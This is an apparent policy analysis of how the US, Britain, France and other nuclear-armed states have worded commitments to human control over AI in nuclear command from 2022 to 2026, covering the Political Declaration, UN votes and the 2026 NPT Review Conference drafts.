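On 16 February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, the United States unveiled a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding guidelines that it hoped other governments would endorse. The first version repeated the joint paper's sentence almost unaltered, but changed "we will" to "States should". A promise by three nuclear powers became advice to all countries, most of which have no nuclear weapons. Unlike the joint paper, the declaration was about AI.

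Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. By then the United States had revised the text and removed the sentence on nuclear weapons. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reprints the new version's ten measures, none of which mentions nuclear weapons, and comments on each. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, had helped to develop the declaration, but he and Jenks do not discuss the omission. The US government has apparently never publicly explained it.

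Washington may have decided to pursue the nuclear promise separately. Jake Sullivan had proposed it to the five nuclear-weapon states in June, and CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails for Military AI* (2023) mentions an American request, separate from the declaration, that other nations agree to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. It seems less likely that some non-nuclear states objected to implying that a decision to use nuclear weapons could be legitimate, because many such states accepted the same wording in Seoul ten months later. The omission is poor evidence that American officials had lost interest, since Dean and Bell were still promoting the promise in 2024.

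The ten remaining measures might matter more than the lost sentence to the people in a warning centre. Steene and Jenks explain that the measures cover weapons, software that supports decisions, and systems that merge intelligence and surveillance data. An American fact sheet describes the norms as applying "regardless of a system's functionality or scope of potential effects". A program that rated the likelihood of a missile attack would presumably fall under them. Under the measures, governments should train the people who use or approve such a program to understand its limits and resist automation bias. They should also test it throughout its life, have senior officials oversee its development if the consequences of failure are high, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

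The 2022 promises contain none of these requirements. However, the declaration requires only that a country's own defence personnel be able to audit its systems, and it commits endorsing governments only to publishing "appropriate information" on how they carry it out. A government could follow or ignore every measure in its nuclear forces without outsiders finding out.

### The House of Lords asks for a ban

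A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems said in a report on 1 December 2023 that the risks of current AI, including escalation, were "of particular concern" in NC3. It recommended that the British government lead international efforts to prohibit AI there. This would go much further than requiring human control, because it would rule out even software that only helped an officer assess a warning.

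In February 2024, the UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) addressed the proposed ban in one paragraph. It repeated the 2022 promise of human political control, including the words "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", but did not say whether ministers accepted the recommendation. Ministers openly rejected other recommendations, such as a request to define autonomous weapons. In effect they refused the ban too, because the promise they repeated allows for AI in strategic systems.

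Ministers made one small change to the 2022 wording. The Ministry of Defence had written that it would "strongly encourage" other nuclear states to make a similar commitment, and ministers now said Britain was "actively encouraging" them to do so. That implies diplomatic work was under way, though ministers named no country they had approached.

The government was much more specific about other weapons. It described human involvement as qualified people exercising judgement at many points in a system's life to direct or limit what it does. These points include testing and training before use, setting limits and monitoring the system during use, and investigating what happened afterwards. Ministers largely agreed with the committee that operators of autonomous weapons need enough training to override them. They were also considering whether independent experts could examine sensitive military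 uses of AI.

Ministers could have said whether any of this applied to a program that informed the prime minister about an attack. The committee had warned that secrecy "must not be used to sidestep accountability". The government answered that it shares classified matters through suitable channels. It had given the committee closed briefings, so some members of the Lords may know more than the public.

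The government refused to define autonomous weapons because it feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems. It thought such a treaty would harm British defence "at the worst possible time", with Russia at war in Ukraine. The same fear may help to explain why it has never defined human control of nuclear weapons, since campaigners could use an exact account of which nuclear tasks humans must perform in the same way. Ministers did not make this argument about nuclear weapons, however, and such an account would also make their promise easier to believe.

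### Seoul, Lima and an act of Congress

The second summit on military AI met in Seoul in September 2024 and produced the Blueprint for Action. According to the Arms Control Association, its supporters stressed that it is "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement. The rest of that sentence matches the joint paper word for word, but it omits "we will" and the reference to long-standing policy. It therefore calls human control important without committing any particular government to maintain it.

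The United States, Britain and France endorsed the Blueprint, as did Pakistan, which became the fourth nuclear-armed state to accept that human control should cover the actions that inform and carry out a nuclear decision. China and Russia did not endorse it.

China accepted a narrower version two months later. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also discussed the risks of developing military AI. American officials had been asking Beijing for such a statement, and it was the two countries' first joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons. But it covered only the decision itself, so both governments could still say they had kept to it if software assessed the warning, ranked the options and transmitted the order.

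In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not tell whether either country had taken any steps in line with the statement. It noted that China had reportedly given Washington little warning of a submarine missile test on 6 July, even though the two governments had previously discussed telling each other about launches.

In December 2024 the United States put a version of the principle into law for the first time. Section 1638 of its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 mentions AI explicitly, which the Pentagon's 2022 statement did not. It states as US policy that AI "should not compromise" the existing principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions".

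"Positive human actions" is a more exact phrase than "in the loop". It means that somebody must act before the order can go ahead, so having an officer watch a system with the power to stop it would not be enough. The phrase also helps answer a question that the 2022 promises left open, whether human crews must launch the missiles. If people must act in executing the president's decision, launchers that fired automatically on receiving a valid code would be very hard to justify.

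Congress left out the actions that inform the president, which is where the armed forces are most likely to use AI. "Should not compromise" is also weaker than the Pentagon's "will maintain", and the declaration carries no penalty. Its main advantage is durability, because a new administration needs Congress to change a statute but can replace a posture review by publishing another one.

### Why the three states voted no in 2025

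The UN General Assembly first took up the risks of AI in nuclear command in autumn 2025. Its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December, demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems until all nuclear weapons are gone. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" this, and to state that AI systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It also calls on governments to tell other states voluntarily how they are carrying this out, as far as national security allows. The resolution is not legally binding.

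In the preamble, the Assembly took note of the statement that China and the United States had made in Lima, and then of a policy that it attributed to France and Britain, quoting the joint paper. It did not mention that the United States was the paper's third author. Perhaps the drafters saw no need to name the same country twice, but anyone who relied on the resolution would think that the United States had promised only human control of the decision.

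All three governments voted against the resolution. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) gives the result as 118 in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The other six opponents were Russia, North Korea, Israel, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state supported it.

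France had explained the three countries' votes on 31 October, when the resolution was still in the Assembly's disarmament committee. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), its delegate addressed the substance in two sentences. The delegate first said that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications, then reiterated the three countries' "long-standing commitment" to human control and repeated the joint paper's wording. In 2022 they had called it a long-standing policy. The three countries, with the United States now under Donald Trump, had renewed the promise together in their own names, this time in response to a text about AI.

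Their complaint about benefits has some basis. In the preamble, the Assembly described in detail how AI could malfunction, produce false output or leave less time to respond. The only benefits it discussed were for disarmament, mainly its verification. It did not mention that better software might reduce false alarms or give a leader longer to think. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, interprets the three governments' statement as referring to benefits for NC3 itself. That interpretation is likely correct, although the statement refers only to AI applications in general.

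Still, the resolution's lack of praise for AI is a weak reason to vote against it rather than abstain. China abstained for what RSIS describes as similar reasons. The scope of the demand may have mattered more to the three governments, although none of them gave this as a reason. In 2022 they promised control over actions "critical" to a nuclear decision, and they could decide for themselves which actions those were. The Assembly asked for control and oversight of NC3 systems without that qualification, and asked each state to explain how it provides them.

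Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the three governments and Russia as having asked for votes on the resolution or parts of it. Delegates voted separately on only two paragraphs, one listing AI's technical weaknesses and the other putting the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. Each passed the Assembly with 104 votes in favour. Nobody forced a separate vote on the demand for human control, which suggests that the principle was less contentious than the description of AI and the prospect of discussing the subject every year.

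In the same session, the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning that the text could lead towards "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. Britain and France neither opposed the resolution nor abstained on it. They were evidently willing to let the UN discuss military AI in general but not AI in nuclear command, while the United States did not want it to discuss either.

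Other nuclear-armed states gave different reasons. According to RSIS, Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan objected that the resolution ignored both risks outside NC3 and differences in how states run such systems and what they disclose about them.

The three governments could say they had already done half of what the Assembly urged, since they had publicly affirmed human control. But none had explained how it puts the principle into practice. RSIS still regards the resolution as useful because it gives non-nuclear states a regular place to ask for an explanation.

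### Macron's offer to Europe

On 2 March 2026 Emmanuel Macron gave a speech on nuclear doctrine at Île Longue, the base of France's missile submarines. He offered European partners what French officials call "forward deterrence". They would join exercises with France's nuclear forces, and in some circumstances France might send nuclear-armed aircraft to their territory. By June ten countries, including Britain, Germany and Poland, were consulting with Paris or had said they intended to.

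The French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons. Maulny (2026), in *Speech by the President on Nuclear Deterrence*, found it odd that some commentators had feared otherwise, because the government had reaffirmed the principle in its July 2025 strategic review. France (2026) told the Review Conference on 1 May that partners would have no share in the ultimate decision, its planning or its execution.

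These assurances cover which country decides and do not address the role of machines. Yet Macron's plans could affect the steps that inform his decision. According to Maulny, Macron named early warning as one of three areas of conventional defence that Europeans need to strengthen, and proposed joint work on threats and intelligence. France had no early-warning system of its own in 2022. If a future president came to rely on a European one, foreign officers and their software would help inform a decision that remained entirely French. Under the joint paper, France would have to ensure that humans controlled the critical parts of that work, including parts done in other countries. The effect would be limited as long as France does not plan to fire on warning of an attack.

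### New national reports

The next NPT Review Conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The five nuclear-weapon states had prepared little together. In February, while Britain was chairing their talks, the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) reported that some of the five considered it impossible to adopt any new measures as a group.

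The United States renewed its own promise in a national report to the Conference. According to the Arms Control Association, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, both in informing a presidential decision to start or end nuclear use and in carrying it out. The Trump administration kept most of the wording from Biden's Nuclear Posture Review, which answers one early worry that a later government could drop a sentence in a policy review without anyone's consent. The United States (2026) told the Conference that it had most recently published its nuclear policies in its new National Defense Strategy and National Security Strategy. It did not mention a new posture review, so the national report seems to be the current statement of the promise.

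In 2022 the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing the president or executing the order. The administration later removed those quoted words. The shorter version could mean that a human must take part in every action, critical or not, or that one person somewhere in each stage is enough. The second reading would weaken the pledge, because a single officer at the end of an automated warning chain would satisfy it. The administration may only have meant to shorten a long sentence.

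Over four years American officials have given at least five versions of the principle, and their coverage varies:

| American text | Informing the decision | Executing it | Ending nuclear use | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Statement with China, November 2024 | No | No | Not explicitly | Discussed alongside |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | No | Yes | Not explicitly | Named |
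| Joint explanation of vote, October 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not explicitly | Named in the sentence before |
| National report, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in the promise itself |

All five leave the decision itself to a human. "Informing" is missing from the statement with China and from the act of Congress. It appears in the joint explanation of vote, but France and Britain had already accepted the word in 2022. Two omissions could be a coincidence, but "informing" is also the word that would most restrict the use of AI.

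France cited the 2022 joint paper in its national report, in a section on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. This was probably the 38-page report covering 2022 to 2026 that France (2025) submitted in March of that year. Until then, the French government seems to have made the promise only jointly with other states, so the report is the closest thing to a national French statement. However, it only refers to the existing text and adds no new detail about AI.

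French diplomats did not promote the pledge in their main speech on disarmament. In *Pillar I*, Lazar-Sury (2026), the head of the French delegation, presented a five-point plan that began with working harder to reduce strategic risks. She did not mention AI or human control. France still described itself as a responsible nuclear-weapon state, language that had irritated many delegations in 2022.

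Britain does not appear to have issued a new text for the Conference. Its position remained the June 2022 promise, which Lord Coaker had repeated in the House of Lords in 2025, and the joint explanation of vote from October 2025. Britain is therefore the only one of the three whose own wording has hardly changed.

### Human control enters the draft and leaves it

Delegates left human control out of the final text in 2022, but it got much further in 2026. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy 2026) compares successive drafts by the Conference president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet. The draft known as Rev. 2 called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapon systems and for measures to reduce the risks of AI. Britain had also used the phrase "at all times" in its 2022 strategy, though there is no evidence that the drafters took it from there.

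Viet circulated the next version, Rev. 3, on 21 May, the day before the Conference ended. He had cut the text from 93 operative paragraphs to 45 and removed the passage on human control, suggesting instead that states discuss "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". He also weakened the rest of the section on risk reduction. Rev. 2 had asked the nuclear-weapon states to keep their forces at the lowest feasible alert, but Rev. 3 only asked them to explore voluntary measures.

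InDepthNews (2026) reports that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command in earlier drafts. That would fit Russia's record, since it voted against the General Assembly's resolution six months earlier and has objected elsewhere to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, on the ground that international law does not define them. The three Western governments might also be suspected of having the passage removed, because they too had voted against the resolution and had wanted the word "benefits" in it. The negotiations were largely private, so one news report is not enough to establish who wanted what. If the report is right, Britain, France and the United States had been ready to accept a text on human control that went further than anything the 2022 Conference discussed.

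The draft InDepthNews described seems to be later than Rev. 3, because it lacked a passage on the Zaporizhzhia power plant that Rev. 3 had kept. The AI language was still missing from it.

Rev. 3 also proposed that delegates at each future Review Conference spend one session on the national report of each nuclear-weapon state, with the UN's disarmament office collecting questions in advance. The Stockholm Initiative had wanted something similar in 2022. A non-nuclear state could have used such a session to test the promises, by asking the American delegation why it had dropped "all actions critical to", or asking France which tasks it considers critical. Instead, the United States held a voluntary event about its report during the Conference, but other states had no right to insist on one.

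None of this took effect. Viet never put the final draft to a decision because he saw there was no consensus. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) attributes the failure to disagreements over Iran's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli war on Iran. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* records that it was the third Review Conference in a row to end without an agreed document. AI was not the cause of the failure, and by the last day little about it remained in the draft to dispute.

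### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

Four other nuclear-armed states have made comparable statements, which the Arms Control Association collects. Russia wrote in its national report to the 2026 Conference that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in nuclear weapons matters, under strict oversight by its top military and political leaders. In addition to the Lima statement, China wrote in a November 2025 white paper that humans must bear "ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control, without singling out nuclear ones. India's foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". Pakistan supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and has urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Of the four, only Pakistan has accepted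 wording, in the Seoul Blueprint, that covers the actions informing a decision.

### After the Conference

France took over the chairmanship of the five-power talks in the summer of 2026. Lazar-Sury (2026), in *Concluding remarks*, was hopeful, saying that all five states had clearly committed themselves to a substantive dialogue on reducing strategic risks. But during the Conference a Chinese official had said that his country "has no interest" in the strategic stability talks Washington was proposing. After it Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that the conditions for a serious strategic dialogue were lacking. In July the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice, and of no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations.

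Presidents Trump and Xi had talked about nuclear weapons during a state visit on 14 and 15 May, while the Conference was still meeting. According to the Arms Control Association, Trump told reporters that the idea of "denuclearization" had received a very positive response but no Chinese commitments. The association's account of the visit does not mention human control.
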